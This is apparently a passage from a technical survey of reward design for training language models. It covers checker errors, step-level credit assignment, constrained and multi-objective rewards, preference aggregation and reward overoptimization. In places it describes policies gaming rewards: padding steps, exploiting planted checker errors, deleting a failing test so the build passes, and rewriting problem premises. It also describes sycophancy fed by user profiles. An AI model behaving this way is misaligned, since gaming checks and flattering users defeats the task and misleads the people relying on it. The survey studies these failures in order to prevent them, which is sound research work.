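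When a checker sometimes rejects correct answers, its rejections become less reliable as the policy improves. The rule-based checker mentioned earlier rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. If the policy solves 20% of problems, only about 3% of the answers this checker rejects are correct, but if the policy solves 80%, the share rises to 29%.

The AI judge with a false-positive rate of 33.6% has the opposite problem of accepting wrong answers. When the policy solves 20% of problems, about 62% of the answers the judge accepts are wrong, compared with 9% when the policy solves 80%. Giving this judge strict priority would do the most harm on hard problems, where most answers are wrong.

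These calculations assume fixed error rates, but the rates can change as the answers change. Gupta and Joshi cite an AI judge that, without reference answers, rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. Checks can also make different errors on different problems, so a single priority for a whole training run may be too strict for some problems and too loose for others.

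In TinyV, a small language model reviews answers that a rule-based checker rejects and can overrule the rejection. This raised policies' scores by 2.6 to 2.8 points and added 6% to the time per training step. But the small model may accept wrong answers, and its false-positive rate is unknown. Other methods correct the training update for known error rates. They work when errors are random, but one failed on wrong answer keys built from the model's own mistakes, even when it had the true error rates. Gupta and Joshi review two such methods, neither of which has been tested against errors that a policy can learn to trigger.

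Nobody has yet shown how to use an automatic check's measured reliability to set its priority over learned preferences. An experiment could plant known errors in an otherwise accurate check, making it reject some correct answers and accept wrong ones that contain a particular phrase. Researchers would train policies with a weighted sum, a gate, strict priority and a rule that adjusts the priority to error rates measured on the policy's latest answers. They would run each method several times and judge correctness using the check without the planted errors. The adjustable rule would be progress if it matched strict priority when the check was accurate and beat all the fixed methods when it was not, including after the policy had learned to use the phrase.

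## Scoring the steps of a long task

Suppose an agent takes 200 actions to repair a program, and the program still fails its tests. Perhaps 199 of the actions were sensible, but the edit at action 40 broke something. An outcome reward gives the whole attempt one score, so GRPO makes all 200 actions less likely. Working out which actions caused the success or failure is the problem of credit assignment, which Marvin Minsky described in 1961.

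Averaging over many attempts separates good actions from bad ones, but slowly. If one action raises the chance of success from 50% to 60%, it takes roughly 200 attempts with the action and 200 without it to see the difference clearly. When every attempt fails, the outcomes don't show which actions were better. Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models*, sampled eight attempts per task from an untrained agent. All eight failed on 9 of 16 household tasks and on 14 of 16 shopping tasks.

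### Process rewards and value models

A process reward model scores each step on its merits, for example by judging whether a line of algebra is valid. A value model, such as the second network that PPO trains, predicts the final result from a partial attempt. If V is the predicted chance of success, a step's credit is

credit = V(after the step) − V(before the step)

Over a whole attempt, these credits add up to the final result minus the first prediction, because the intermediate predictions cancel, as in potential-based shaping. Extra steps therefore add nothing to the total unless they change the result. Process rewards lack this limit, so if every plausible step earns 0.8, a policy can double its total by writing twice as many steps.

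Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bringing Value Models Back* that value models also resist reward hacking, because they serve as a baseline and don't change the objective on average. This holds exactly when the credit is the final result minus V(before the step), because an error in V then shifts the credit of every possible next action equally. With the formula above, the policy can still gain by moving into situations that the value model overrates. Using the final result is safer but noisier, because each step's credit again depends on everything that happens afterwards. PPO usually mixes the two formulas.

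A value also depends on the policy. A half-finished proof may have a value of 0.9 under a strong model and 0.2 under a weak one, even though every line in it is correct. A value model therefore has to be retrained as the policy improves, whereas a correct judgement that a line of algebra is valid does not need updating.

### Labelling steps by sampling continuations

People can label steps directly, as they did for OpenAI's PRM800K dataset, which contains about 800,000 labels on steps in mathematics solutions. Few developers can afford this much human labelling for each new kind of task, so many estimate the labels instead. They stop an attempt partway, let the policy finish it several times from there and count the successes.

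Suppose 6 of 8 continuations succeed when started just before a step, but only 2 of 8 succeed when started just after it. The estimated chance of success falls from 0.75 to 0.25, which suggests the step was a mistake. But with only eight samples per estimate, the 95% confidence intervals overlap, running from about 0.41 to 0.93 before the step and from 0.07 to 0.59 after it. If the true chance stayed at 50% throughout a 200-step task, luck alone would produce a drop this large at about 4% of the steps, or about eight false alarms.

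Halving the error takes four times as many continuations, and the method already requires a lot of computation. Running eight continuations from each of 200 points, with an average of 100 actions left, takes 160,000 actions, or 800 times the length of the original attempt. The environment must also be able to return to each point, which is impossible once an agent has sent an email.

Sampling has a second problem that more samples would not fix. It measures the policy's chance of reaching the right answer from a step, which is what a value model needs but is a poor guide to whether the step is correct. Suppose a solution drops a minus sign, and six of eight continuations either notice the mistake or make another one that cancels it. The estimate is still 0.75, so the faulty step looks sound. Conversely, a correct step towards a difficult proof can lower the estimate because the policy can't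 finish that proof. In their survey, Zhong and colleagues cite a finding that process reward models trained on sampled labels are worse at identifying wrong steps than AI judges are.

### Asking an AI judge about each step

Fan and colleagues used a commercial model that answers yes-or-no questions with a probability. For every action, they asked whether it had made progress towards completing the task. They then calculated

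step credit = (probability − average for the task) / standard deviation

and added this to the usual GRPO advantage. If the average is 0.3 and the standard deviation 0.2, an action with a probability of 0.9 gets a credit of 3, and a pointless repeat with a probability of 0.05 gets −1.25. These credits exist even when every attempt fails.

The policy was Qwen2.5-1.5B. The table gives success rates on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated shop. GiGPO is an existing method that compares actions taken in identical situations across different attempts.

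| Training method | ALFWorld, familiar rooms | ALFWorld, new rooms | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 66.3 | 63.7 | 59.1 |
| GRPO with step credit | 90.0 | 92.9 | 72.2 |
| GiGPO | 86.3 | 86.6 | 66.1 |
| GiGPO with step credit | 91.3 | 93.5 | 69.6 |

The gain over plain GRPO is large, but in familiar rooms GiGPO achieves most of it without a judge. Scoring cost less than $20 per ALFWorld run and took less than 2% of the training time.

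The judge mattered more than having some score for each step. When Fan and colleagues replaced it with a rule that rewarded any valid action that had an effect and wasn't a repeat, the policy learned to look around and check its inventory. After 60 rounds it succeeded in 11% of familiar rooms, compared with 37% for plain GRPO and 72% with the judge. (Each figure comes from one run.)

Even accurate judgements can push a policy in the wrong direction. An untrained shopping agent usually buys the wrong product, so its purchases score low and its searches score high. Comparing all actions with one average therefore taught the agent to search more and buy less. Fan and colleagues fixed this by comparing each action only with actions of the same kind. Someone has to notice the problem before applying this fix, but they can do so before training starts by comparing the average scores of each kind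 of action.

A single score per step can also hide a conflict between progress and compliance. For example, an agent that deletes a failing test brings the build closer to passing but violates the task's requirements. *ProCAP* (Zhong, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge to label each step separately for compliance, use of available information, and progress, and caps the step's credit if it fails on compliance.

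The title of Fan and colleagues' paper claims too much. They tested one small policy on two benchmarks, and the ALFWorld episodes lasted at most 50 steps. The judge was also told whether each attempt had succeeded, an advantage that a judge of unfinished work would lack. On ALFWorld, it did not simply repeat that result, because its scores depended much more on the kind of step than on the outcome.

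### Whether predictions carry over to new models and tasks

A step scorer is most useful if it works on agents and tasks that it did not learn from. In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) tested this for predictions of whether a whole attempt will succeed. Their model, Precog-RM, turns an agent's actions and the environment's responses into a point in a learned space. For each new task, it receives a few labelled attempts and averages the points for the successes and the failures separately. It then predicts success or failure for another attempt according to which average is nearer.

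Discrimination is the probability that a randomly chosen successful attempt scores above a randomly chosen failed one, so guessing gives 0.5. When Precog-RM was trained on attempts by one language model, its discrimination on an unseen model averaged 0.795. Adding a second model to the training pool raised this to 0.835, close to the 0.86 it reached on models it had trained on. Both pools used the same tasks, so the gain came from the variety of models.

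On unseen benchmarks, by contrast, the trained versions did worse than an untrained network with random weights. On customer-service tasks, versions trained on other benchmarks scored between 0.763 and 0.816, while the untrained network scored 0.829. The untrained network beats guessing because it also receives the labelled attempts. The other two benchmarks showed the same pattern. Training on one domain had apparently removed distinctions that mattered in another.

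Precog-RM can also predict the result partway through an attempt. Gill and colleagues used these predictions to stop some attempts early during GRPO training, and gave each stopped attempt its predicted outcome as the reward. One setting saved 47.3% of the compute, but the trained policy solved 31.9% of test tasks, compared with 35.0% after ordinary training and 20.8% before training. A more cautious setting saved 10.1% of the compute with no measurable loss. These results don't show that Precog-RM can identify the step that decided an attempt.

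The earlier steps of a task don't always determine whether the final answer is right. In simulated medical interviews, Gill and colleagues kept each interview fixed and had the model give its final diagnosis ten more times. For GPT-5-mini, 34% of interviews led to a real mixture of right and wrong diagnoses. It would be a mistake to blame the wrong diagnoses on the questions asked in those interviews, because the same questions also led to correct ones.

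### Value models that reason first

Ordinary value models produce a number in a single pass. Shan and colleagues found that enlarging such models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters barely reduced their error, and that results varied widely between training runs. They suggest that predicting success can require more sequential computation than one pass allows. Their generative critic writes out its reasoning before giving a score from 0 to 10, and its prompt includes the policy's size and average success rate. Training rewards it with

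1 − (actual result − prediction)²

If a partial solution leads to success 30% of the time, the critic gets the highest average reward by predicting 0.3, so overestimating does not increase its reward.

Shan and colleagues trained both kinds of critic on one set of mathematics problems, then measured their mean squared error on other sets.

| Test set | Ordinary critic | Generative critic | Reduction |
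|---|---|---|---|
| Same source as training | 0.067 | 0.053 | 20% |
| Easier mathematics (MATH500) | 0.131 | 0.080 | 39% |
| Harder mathematics (AIME 2024) | 0.052 | 0.025 | 52% |
| General science (GPQA) | 0.058 | 0.030 | 49% |

Squaring the errors makes the improvement look larger than it is. On the harder mathematics, the typical error fell by roughly a third, from about 0.23 to 0.16. When the critics had to pick the best of eight possible next passages, the generative critic was right 33% of the time and the ordinary critic 20%, compared with 12.5% for random guessing.

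The trained policy gained less, averaging 51.9% across six tests, compared with 50.4% with the ordinary critic and 50.2% with GRPO. Most of the gain came from two of the tests. Each round took about 2.1 times as much compute as standard PPO. All the policy training was on mathematics.

General ability does not replace training on the policy's own results. GPT-5, prompted to predict success, had an error of 0.129, compared with 0.051 for the trained 8-billion-parameter critic. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes a method called SWEET-RL, which helps the critic in another way, by giving it information during training that the policy does not receive.

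### Checking the physics when every answer is wrong

A program can sometimes check the intermediate steps of a derivation. *Axiomatic World Modeling for Physics Reasoning* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies models that change the premises of a problem to make their working consistent. In one example, a ball slides along a horizontal rail, but the model treats one end of the rail as higher. It gets a negative squared speed, then sets the problem's electric field to zero to remove the contradiction.

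Their method has the policy first describe the physical setup and then write its derivation as pseudocode. The reward has three parts:

reward = 0.4 × modelling score + 0.4 × solving score + 0.2 × answer score

The modelling score measures how well the described setup matches a reference. For the solving score, a small language model translates the derivation into a program, and automatic tests check, for example, whether energy is conserved and whether the results respond correctly to changed inputs.

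Among attempts in which every final answer was wrong, 64.1% still received some credit from the solving score. The share of groups in which all eight attempts received the same reward, and so gave GRPO no training signal, fell from 29.9% to 9.3%. These figures come from the executable tests, not from the modelling score.

The extra signal seems to have helped. An 8-billion-parameter policy scored 47.9% on held-out problems, compared with 32.8% when the reward depended only on the answer. The result fell from 47.9% to 45.3% without the modelling score, and to 44.0% without the solving score. The policy had also been fine-tuned on solutions rewritten in the new format, but a judge-based method given the same solutions reached only 32.9%.

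The tests had a false-positive rate of 15.8%, mostly because a derivation could satisfy every tested relation and then go wrong in the last simplification. They also fully rejected 4.9% of correct derivations that ran successfully. The answer score catches some of the false positives, much as ranking by correctness before process score does. A more serious limitation is that the tests were built from reference solutions, which an agent doing new work does not have. Building them cost only $5.35 for 1,080 problems.

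### Whether step scores are worth their cost

DeepSeek tried process reward models while developing R1 and listed them among its unsuccessful attempts. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives three reasons. Steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Judging whether a step is correct is also hard, because automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. Finally, a learned process reward leads to reward hacking, and retraining it complicates the whole system. The models were good at choosing among finished answers, but in large-scale training their benefit was small relative to the extra compute they required. DeepSeek added that its failure did not prove the approach unworkable.

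Later work answers some of these objections for agents. An agent's step can be naturally defined as one action and the response to it, and the response gives a judge evidence that a line of reasoning lacks. Fan and colleagues' judge also needed little compute. But their result does not overturn DeepSeek's, because a 1.5-billion-parameter policy that usually fails has far more to gain from extra signal than a large model that often succeeds. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-task agents, cites evidence that smaller models benefit from rewards in stages, while larger ones learn faster from simpler dense rewards.

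Evidence from larger agents is limited. *T1* (2026) trained a 122-billion-parameter model with PPO and a value model of the same size. Reinforcement learning raised its average reward on a benchmark of long terminal tasks from 23.6 to 27.9, but there was no run without the value model, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from it. DeepSeek's doubt still seems reasonable for mathematics at scale. The case for step scores is stronger for agents that rarely succeed, because outcome rewards give them little to learn from.

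### Tasks that last for days

None of these experiments tested step scores on tasks that take days, and several of the methods would be impractical at that length. Labelling one three-day attempt at 100 points, with eight continuations from each, would take about 1,200 days of agent time. Attempts would also diverge too much for GiGPO to find identical situations to compare.

Judging from the record is difficult too. Gill and colleagues note that agents' attempts already often run to 100,000 to 500,000 tokens or more, and MiniMax trained its M2.5 model with contexts of up to 200,000 tokens. A judge that reads only an extract may miss the connection between a note the agent saved and a mistake that note caused two days later. Some good steps also look like setbacks. For example, reorganising a program may break its tests for a day but make the rest of the work possible.

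If a value model assigned credit to each step of a 1,000-step task, the credit would be mostly noise, because most steps change the chance of success by far less than 0.16, the typical error of the best critic above on mathematics. Scoring larger units, such as a design decision and the work that follows from it, would help, but nobody has shown how to divide an open-ended task into these units reliably.

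Researchers could start by testing a step scorer on tasks where they already know the cause of failure, such as a false assumption planted in the instructions on the first day. The scorer should penalize the step where the agent could have checked the assumption, not the failed test two days later. Step scores must also improve training, which is a harder requirement. A policy trained with them must complete more tasks of a kind withheld from the scorer than a policy trained on outcomes alone, when both use the same total compute, including the compute used for scoring. Its step scores should also not keep rising once its completion rate has levelled off.

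## Rewards for several goals, and for people who disagree

Reinforcement learning needs one number for each answer, but a developer may want answers to be both accurate and harmless, and users may disagree about what makes an answer good. Combining these goals and preferences into one number settles how much of one goal to give up for another and whose preferences lose out when people disagree. In ordinary training, nobody makes the second decision openly, because it follows from the formula used to fit the reward model.

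### What a weighted sum misses

A vector reward keeps a separate score for each goal. Suppose a developer has three policies that score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45) for accuracy and harmlessness. None of them is worse than another on both goals. A weighted sum that gives accuracy the weight w and harmlessness 1 − w scores the policies

w, 1 − w and 0.45

The larger of w and 1 − w is always at least 0.5, so no choice of weights selects the balanced policy. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) addresses this limit by changing the weights during training, and reports better trade-offs in fewer steps than fixed weights achieve.

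The loss matters only if each answer has to do well on both goals. A policy that acted like the first policy half the time and like the second the other half would average (0.5, 0.5), which beats the balanced policy, but each answer would be either accurate and harmful or harmless and wrong. To avoid this, a developer can score each answer by its lowest score on any goal, which gives the three policies 0, 0 and 0.45. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) describes a related rule, Chebyshev scalarisation, as a way to keep safety above a required minimum. On its own, maximising the lowest score doesn't guarantee that it reaches any particular level, and it makes sense only if the scores share a scale. GDPO, described earlier, rescales each reward separately, but the developer still has to choose the weights.

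### Letting the user set the weights

A developer could leave the choice of weights to the user. As *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) points out, the usual method needs a new training run for each set of weights. The earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty suggests a cheaper way. If a developer trains one policy per goal from the same starting policy and with the same β, the best policy for weights w and 1 − w is

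π(y|x) ∝ π₁(y|x)^w × π₂(y|x)^(1−w)

Suppose the accuracy policy gives answer A 80% of the time and answer B 20%, and the harmlessness policy does the reverse. A user who gives accuracy a weight of 0.75 would get A 67% of the time, without further training. The formula is exact for whole answers but approximate in practice, because a language model writes one token at a time.

People may not know which weights they want, as the earlier study of harm recovery suggests. A user could also set the weight on harmlessness to zero, which might harm other people.

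### Putting a limit on one goal

With a constraint, the developer states a limit instead of a weight:

maximise average reward, subject to average cost ≤ limit

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied this to language models. Annotators ranked pairs of answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and labelled each answer safe or unsafe. The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model, while the harmlessness rankings and safety labels trained a cost model. The labels trained the cost model to score unsafe answers above zero and safe ones below, which provided the zero point needed to set a limit and missing from comparisons alone.

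Training maximises the reward minus λ times the cost, where λ is a multiplier that changes as training proceeds:

ln(new λ) = ln λ + α × λ × (average cost − limit)

In the last of three rounds, the limit on average cost was −3, λ started at 1 and α was 0.04. An average cost of −1 would be two points over the limit and raise λ to 1.08, so the next update would penalise harm more. An average cost of −5 would lower λ to 0.92 and give helpfulness more relative weight.

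Over the three rounds, the share of harmful answers on the test prompts fell from 53.1% to 2.5%, and people also rated the answers more helpful. These gains came partly from new prompts written to provoke harmful answers, not only from the constraint. In a closer comparison judged by GPT-4, the adjustable multiplier did better than all seven fixed weights tested, which were between 0.01 and 100.

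At any moment, however, λ is a weight, so the method can miss the same policies that a weighted sum misses. If the developer in the first example required an average harmlessness of at least 0.4, training could settle on a mixture of the two extreme policies that averages (0.6, 0.4). This mixture meets the requirement even though 60% of its answers score zero for harmlessness.

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, found this problem in practice and called it "safety compensation". Two answers with costs of −10 and +5 average −2.5, which satisfies a limit of zero even though the second answer is unsafe. One of their starting models had an average cost below the limit while nearly half its answers were unsafe, and training with the average limit made it no safer. Their method counts only costs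 above zero, so the two answers average 2.5 and the penalty still applies. This reduced the number of unsafe answers. However, when the cost model wrongly flags a harmless answer, safe answers no longer offset the mistake, which could encourage needless refusals.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF does not formally guarantee that the trained model meets its limit on harm, and develops a version that meets the limit with high probability. This guarantee still depends on how the cost model measures harm.

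### Ethical rules as limits

A constraint seems a natural way to express an ethical rule, because some harms should not become acceptable however useful the answer is. But people disagree about where the limit belongs, and the cost model is itself learned from disputed judgements.

Safe RLHF illustrates both problems. Dai and colleagues set the limit by hand, at 0 in the first round and −3 afterwards. Their 14 categories of harm include animal abuse and terrorism, which few people would contest, but also "Controversial Topics, Politics". They kept the 70 of about 200 candidate annotators who matched the research team's answers at least 90% of the time in a test. Even these annotators agreed on safety only 66.5% of the time. A cost model trained on data from all three rounds classified 85.8% of test answers correctly. Such judgements can remain in use for years. *Robust General Utility for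 Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still used this cost model three years later.

The objection applies equally to a weighted sum, which needs the same cost model and leaves the limit implicit in a weight. People can at least debate a stated limit, although "an average cost of −3" means little to anyone outside the project. A limit such as one harmful answer in 10,000 would be easier to debate, but enforcing it requires a cost model that is accurate about rare events.

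### How one reward settles a disagreement

Suppose 60% of people prefer a short answer to some question and 40% prefer a long one. The Bradley–Terry model fits a reward gap of

ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41

in favour of the short answer. A policy that maximises this reward always writes short answers, so the 40% never get what they want. A KL penalty softens this only if it is strong. If both lengths were equally likely at the start, the policy writes short answers 60% of the time at β = 1 and 98% of the time at β = 0.1.

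The gap also doesn't measure how much each group cares. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the hypothetical example of a college-admissions assistant whose users mostly come from high-income families. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training removes mentions of it from the assistant's answers. This helps the majority slightly and badly harms the students who need the grant to afford college.

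With more than two answers, the result can depend on which answers the developer sampled. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with enough data and a flexible enough model, Bradley–Terry training ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the share of people who prefer it to another answer, averaged over the other answers. Suppose the developer adds a padded copy of the long answer that everyone likes slightly less than the original. The 40% still prefer either long version to the short one.

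| Answer | Prefer it to short | Prefer it to long | Prefer it to padded | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Long | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Padded | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The long answer now gets the highest reward, although nobody's preferences have changed and 60% still prefer the short one. Language models often produce near-copies. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes a correction that gives less weight to answers with close neighbours, but someone has to define how similar two answers must be to count as close.

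Annotators can also gain by lying. If just over a third of the people who prefer short answers claimed to prefer the padded answer to the long one, the long answer's average would fall below 60% and the short answer would win again.

A reward model can rank one answer below another even when every annotator preferred the first. Halpern and colleagues cite a proof that this can happen because real reward models score every answer with one set of parameters. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) reports that reweighting the Bradley–Terry loss can prevent this.

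### Choosing a better voting rule

Social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, offers alternatives to Borda count. A maximal lottery is a mixture of answers that no other mixture beats in a majority vote, on average. In the example, the short answer beats both long versions by 60% to 40%, so the lottery always picks it, with or without the padded copy. It mixes answers when majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Nash learning from human feedback trains a policy towards a maximal lottery by having it compete against versions of itself.

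*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) defines a training method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average benefit to people to the average benefit the method delivers. When people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and reflect their interests with a sensitivity of η, Nash learning has a distortion of about η/2 for large η, which is the lowest that any method can guarantee from such data. Ordinary reward learning without a KL penalty has a distortion of at least about η. Typical losses may be much smaller than these worst cases.

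Nash learning does nothing for the 40%, however, because a majority that always wins still takes everything. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes representing groups in proportion to their size. In the example, the policy would write short answers 60% of the time. But a random user would then get the preferred length only

0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%

of the time, compared with 60% if every answer were short. Proportional mixing spreads the disappointment more fairly and increases the total. It makes most sense when the system cannot find out who is asking.

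### Modelling the spread of preferences

Distributional preference learning trains a single reward model to predict a range of scores for each answer. A wide range suggests that people may disagree about the answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on a dataset in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The model detected the conflict without data on which instructions each annotator had received. Using the low end of each range as the answer's score greatly reduced how often the model favoured the harmful answer to a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around safety training.

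The range alone cannot be used to tell why the scores differ, because annotators' mistakes can widen it as much as a real conflict of values. The policy still has to give everyone the same answer, and a pessimistic score favours bland answers that nobody strongly dislikes.

Collecting more than one comparison from each person would help with the first problem. Suppose people choose the shorter answer 60% of the time. With one comparison per person, it is impossible to tell whether 60% of people firmly prefer short answers and the rest firmly prefer long ones, or whether each person picks the short answer with 60% probability. Two similar comparisons per person would distinguish these cases, because everyone would choose the same length both times in the first case, but only 52% would in the second. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person are enough to recover the whole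 mixture of preferences, under certain assumptions about its structure.

### Separate rewards for groups and individuals

Another option is to sort annotators into groups, by demographics or past choices, and train a reward model for each. In the example, one policy would write short answers and another long ones, and users could choose between them. However, someone has to define the groups, and a person who wants short news summaries and long medical explanations fits neither. Each reward model would also still favour the majority's preferences within its group.

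Personal reward models take this to its limit. Few people will label enough answers to train a whole model, so most methods learn a set of shared components from everyone and estimate only a few numbers per person:

personal reward = shared quality + Σ (personal weight × component)

Even these are hard to estimate. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) allows 50 comparisons for each new user of a summarisation dataset. If someone picks the shorter summary in 30 of 50, the 95% confidence interval for that preference runs from about 46% to 74%, so the data don't show which length the person prefers. Many systems skip the estimation and put the person's past comparisons in the reward model's prompt. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that such models fail to pick up which answers the person preferred in those comparisons. Its method instead updates a small set of weights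 for each user.

Personal rewards also require a record of each person's choices, which may reveal an illness or a political view that the person never mentioned. A reward fitted to what someone approves of may also favour flattery. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that stored user profiles were associated with more agreement from several models, though not from GPT 5.1. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), which used synthetic users, profiles that matched the user increased inappropriate agreement. Both studies put the profile in the model's context instead of training on a personal reward, so they provide only indirect evidence that such rewards favour flattery. Training could make the problem worse, since it would reward agreement directly.

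### Personalized RewardBench

*Personalized RewardBench*, from April 2026, tests whether reward models can recognise what a particular person wants. It uses 2,830 questions about the arts, lifestyle and society, each from a different user and paired with criteria for what that user wanted to know. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that followed the criteria and another designed to avoid them.

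Human annotators rated the preferred answers 4.8 to 4.9 out of 5 for meeting the personal criteria and the rejected ones 1.4 to 1.5. The paper states that the answers differ only in this respect, but the rejected answers also scored lower for helpfulness (4.3 to 4.6, compared with 4.9 to 5.0). A reward model can therefore get some pairs right by judging general quality.

The standard models received no information about the user in this test. The best of them, Gemini 3 Flash itself, chose correctly in 72% to 76% of pairs, depending on the subject. When it could see the user's actual criteria, it reached 98% to 99%. So the model can easily check an answer against someone's wishes but has difficulty working out what they are. Giving standard reward models the user's raw history lowered their accuracy. Having a separate model first predict the user's criteria from that history recovered the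 loss and often raised accuracy above the original score.

A plain Bradley–Terry model with three billion parameters, trained without a summary of the user, scored 69% to 71% and beat every method designed for personal rewards in all three subjects. Those methods may have been at a disadvantage, because they normally use several questions per person and the benchmark has only one.

The correlations given earlier, 0.26 for best-of-N and 0.37 for PPO, do not support the paper's claim that accuracy on the benchmark is a "faithful predictor" of how a reward model will steer a policy, even though two older personal benchmarks did worse. They come from only six reward models, and a correlation across so few would need to be nearly 0.9 to rule out chance. The highest-scoring model trained the best policy, but the lowest-scoring trained the second best. PPO also ran without a KL penalty, and two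 of the six policies ended up worse than before training, so over-optimisation may have affected the ranking as much as any failure to recognise personal preferences.

### Who should set the weights

Better data about annotators cannot settle how to weigh one person against another, because the data doesn't show which rule to use for combining their preferences. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 points to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. Both average 2, so a developer who maximises the average is indifferent between them. Multiplying the values for one person from each half gives 4 and 3, so a developer who maximises the product chooses the answer that treats everyone alike. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says that DPO also lacks "a theory of whose preferences count". Writing down principles for an AI judge doesn't avoid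 the problem, because people also disagree about the principles.

A partial answer is to let users make only some of the decisions. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) combines adjustable weights on some goals with fixed limits on others. Users could set the weights for matters that mainly affect themselves, such as length and tone, while the limits protect other people. Someone must still decide which goals belong in each category. Political subjects are a hard case, because a user may reasonably want answers from one point of view, while a society may have reason to worry if everyone gets such answers.

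The technical side is easier to test. Researchers could collect several comparisons from each of a few thousand people, train separate policies using a single reward, group rewards, personal rewards and a voting rule, and have the same people judge the results on new questions. A method would be an improvement if it raised satisfaction in the least satisfied group without lowering the average much. It should also leave factual accuracy unchanged on questions where the user starts with a false belief, because a method could otherwise raise satisfaction by agreeing with each user.

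## Choosing how hard to optimise, and when to retrain the reward model

A developer who trains a policy against a learned reward has to decide when to stop. The learned reward gives little guidance, because it usually keeps rising after the reference reward has peaked. The developer can stop when the reference reward peaks, or label some of the policy's latest answers, update the reward model and continue training. Retraining takes more work but may allow further improvement.

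### The first measurements of the peak

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large reward model in place of human annotators. It labelled the comparisons that trained smaller reward models, and it then served as the reference reward. For best-of-N sampling, the results fitted a simple formula:

gain in reference reward = d × (a − b × d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and a and b are constants that differ between reward models. Picking the best of N answers gives a KL divergence of ln N − (N − 1)/N. If a is 1 and b is 0.25, the gain peaks at 1.0 when d is 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers. Picking the best of 8,000 reduces the gain to 0.83, even though the chosen answer has a higher proxy score.

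Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, with ln d in place of the second d. It also moved the policy much further from its starting point than best-of-N did for the same gain, so a divergence limit that is safe for one method can't be assumed safe for the other. Adding a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early, and did not raise the reference reward at a given divergence.

### What a given number of comparisons can support

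Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simplified model. Each possible response has a true reward, drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A given prompt makes a random share p of the responses relevant. The developer has M comparisons, chosen without knowing the rewards or the prompt. The starting policy ignores rewards, so its responses are average. The trained policy can use the comparisons but has a divergence budget of K. Its gain over the starting policy is then at most

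σ × √( 2 × min( K, ln(1 + 2pM) ) )

The proof derives a separate limit from the budget and from the data, and the smaller one applies.

**The budget.** A policy that stays close to one that ignores rewards cannot pick good responses very often. For any positive number t, an inequality from information theory limits the gain to

K/t + tσ²/2

Setting t to √(2K)/σ gives the tightest limit, σ√(2K). For example, when σ = 1 and K = 2, t is 2 and the limit is 1 + 1 = 2.

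The data limit how much reward the policy can gain, because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. The data contain no information about any other response, so choosing one gives an average reward. For a given prompt, about 2pM of the compared responses are relevant, and the policy can do no better than pick the best of them. On average, the best of n draws from a normal distribution is at most σ√(2 ln n) above the mean. The extra 1 in the formula accounts for the option of choosing an average response. This limit would hold even if the data included the exact reward of every compared response.

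The table gives the limits for σ = 1 and p = 0.01.

| Comparisons (M) | Relevant compared responses | Budget at which the data limit takes over | Cap on the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 3.0 | 2.47 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 5.3 | 3.26 |
| 100,000 | 2,000 | 7.6 | 3.90 |
| 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 9.9 | 4.45 |

With 10,000 comparisons, a budget above 5.3 cannot raise the cap. Ten times as many comparisons raise the cap by only 0.64 and the useful budget by about 2.3 (ln 10).

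Aouad and colleagues also prove that a policy can get within a constant factor of a similar limit. Their method compares every pair among about √(2M) responses to produce a full ranking. The policy then draws up to e^K relevant responses at random and picks the highest-ranked one. When the labels are noisy, ranking responses by the share of comparisons they win works nearly as well, provided M is large.

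However, the guarantee is loose at realistic sizes. With p = 0.01 and 100,000 comparisons, the method ranks 447 responses, of which only four or five suit a typical prompt. The gain from picking the best of these is about 1.0, far below the cap of 3.90. With 10,000 comparisons, the guarantee does not apply.

The model's most important assumption is that answers are independent, so comparing two answers about chest pain gives no information about a third, similar answer. A real reward model learns features that many answers share, so it could in principle exceed the cap. It can also learn a shortcut and misjudge thousands of answers at once.

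The theory also assumes the best possible proxy, which scores each response at its expected true reward given the data. On average, such a proxy does not overrate the responses it selects, so the true gain levels off and never falls. The result therefore shows when more optimisation stops helping, but not when it starts to do harm.

### Testing the data rule

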